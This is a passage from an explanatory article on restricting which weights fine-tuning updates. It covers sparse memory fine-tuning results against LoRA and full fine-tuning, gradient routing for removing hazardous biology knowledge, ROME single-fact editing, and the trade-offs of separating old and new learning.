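N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and n is the number of those that read the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the reads in a training batch, and 999 of 1,000 background batches also read it. A second slot accounts for 0.1% of the reads, but only 9 background batches read it. The second slot's score is about 460 times as high, so the training step is much more likely to update it.

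The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Training updated only 500 slots per step, or 0.05% of the table. The model's score on other factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning at the same amount of new learning.

This is some of the best evidence that limiting which weights an update changes prevents damage, because the methods learned about equally well. The memory layer alone does not explain the result, since full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused much more forgetting. The optimizer explains only part of it. The sparse method used plain gradient descent while the others used AdamW, but it still forgot less when all three used AdamW.

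The original model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) showed how to add such layers to an existing model. The same group then compared methods in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They added memories to three layers of a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. Each step selected 512 of the 16,384 value rows in each memory (about 3%) to update. These rows contain about 1.4 million weights in total, compared with 9 million trained by LoRA and 494 million by full fine-tuning.

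The table shows accuracy on medical and trivia questions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The first of the two sparse rows selects slots with a new rule, and the second with the rule Lin's team used.

| Training | Medical accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, new rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
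| Sparse memory, Lin's rule | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse model with the new rule kept its old abilities but gained only about half as much on medical questions as LoRA and full fine-tuning did. With Lin's rule, it learned almost nothing, so its good performance on trivia doesn't count in that rule's favor. A fairer test would stop LoRA and full fine-tuning once they had gained 2.5 points and measure their forgetting then.

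The 3% figure also covers only the rows that receive a gradient, and other rows may change too. Gupta and colleagues used AdamW and set the gradients of the other rows to zero. Unless the optimizer skips those rows, momentum keeps moving any that earlier steps selected. Lin and colleagues gave this kind of interaction as a reason for trying plain gradient descent.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

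Sparse memory fine-tuning looks for suitable places in a model that already exists. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, decides in advance where the model will store certain material. The developer reserves some weights for a subject, such as dangerous biology, and labels the training texts about it. The program calculates each text's gradient as usual, then multiplies it by a mask of ones and zeros:

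```
Δw = −η × mask × gradient
```

For a biology text, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others, so the text updates only the reserved weights. Other texts update the remaining weights, and in some versions the reserved ones too. The network still uses all its weights to process a biology text, so the reserved weights learn to add whatever the others lack. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes that contribution.

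This can work even if some biology texts have no label. Suppose the right output for such a text is 1, the shared weights contribute 0.2, and the reserved weights already contribute 0.7. The error is 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the unlabeled text changes the shared weights about an eighth as much as it otherwise would. Deleting the reserved weights reduces the output from 0.9 to 0.2.

In 2025, Shilov and colleagues tested a variant called selective gradient masking on a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, deleting the reserved weights removed the model's knowledge of biology with less harm to its other knowledge than leaving the labeled biology texts out of training. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after an unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal signals. This suggests that much less of the biology had reached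 the shared weights during training.

The separation keeps the shared weights from learning the ordinary grammar, chemistry and statistics in texts labeled as biology. If the model comes to rely on the reserved weights for other subjects, deleting them also harms its performance on those subjects. Some versions prevent this by switching the reserved weights off while the model trains on ordinary text.

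### Editing a single fact

Direct editing writes one new association into a chosen matrix without the usual series of training steps. The best-known method is ROME, short for "rank-one model editing", which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. The key k is the matrix's input when the model reads the subject's name. A short optimization finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix W so that k produces v:

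```
new W = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (u·k),   where u = C⁻¹k
```

C is the average outer product of ordinary keys with themselves, so it captures which directions are common among those keys. The added term is an outer product, so it has rank one and normally changes every entry of the matrix. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the correction (v − Wk) multiplied by (u·k′)/(u·k).

Using u instead of k makes the average squared disturbance of other keys as small as possible. Suppose the key to edit is (0.6, 0.8), and C has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first direction is much more common. An edit along k would pass 60% of the correction on to the key (1, 0) and 80% to the key (0, 1). With u, these figures become about 9% and 118%. The average squared disturbance falls by about two-thirds, but rare keys are disturbed more.

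One edit is usually a small change, but later edits don't correct for the shifts that earlier ones caused in other answers. Even with random keys, the noise from many edits builds up as it does in the linear memory, and edits to similar facts distort old answers much sooner. If each edit's key overlaps by 0.1 with the same old key and the corrections all point in the same direction, ten edits shift the old answer by one full correction.

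Akshat Gupta and colleagues found such a build-up in 2024 when they made many edits to the same model in sequence. The model's recall of earlier edits and its general abilities declined gradually at first and then collapsed. So even though each direct edit changes only one matrix along one direction, many edits together can affect more than the facts they target.

### What separation costs

When two keys overlap, correcting the answer stored under one can damage the answer stored under the other, but it can also improve it. In the linear memory, if two ways of asking for the capital of France have keys with an overlap of 0.6, learning the answer to one supplies 60% of the answer to the other. A rule that forbids any update along the first key prevents the damage when the answers differ, but also prevents the improvement when they are the same.

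Complete separation also reduces the number of keys a linear memory can hold, because far fewer keys can be at right angles to each other than can overlap slightly.

Successful methods separate old and new learning only partly. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues used EWC to train a network on two very similar digit tasks, both tasks relied on much the same weights. When the tasks were very different, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output.

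Learning even a single fact with sparse memory requires some sharing of slots. The model reads partly different slots for different paraphrases of a fact, and it can answer a question about the fact only if it reads some of the slots that training updated. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the paraphrases of its fact typically had 100 to 500 slots in common. In three examples they examined closely, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Updating too few slots risks missing the ones the model reads for the question, while updating more increases the damage to other facts.

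Choosing which weights an update may change is hardest when tasks are partly alike. In one regime of the two-task model that Marchetta and colleagues analyzed, interference was greatest at intermediate similarity. Freezing the hidden units that mattered most for the first task greatly reduced forgetting, and the network still learned the second task well. But the network had twice as many hidden units as either task required, so it could learn the second task with some of them frozen.
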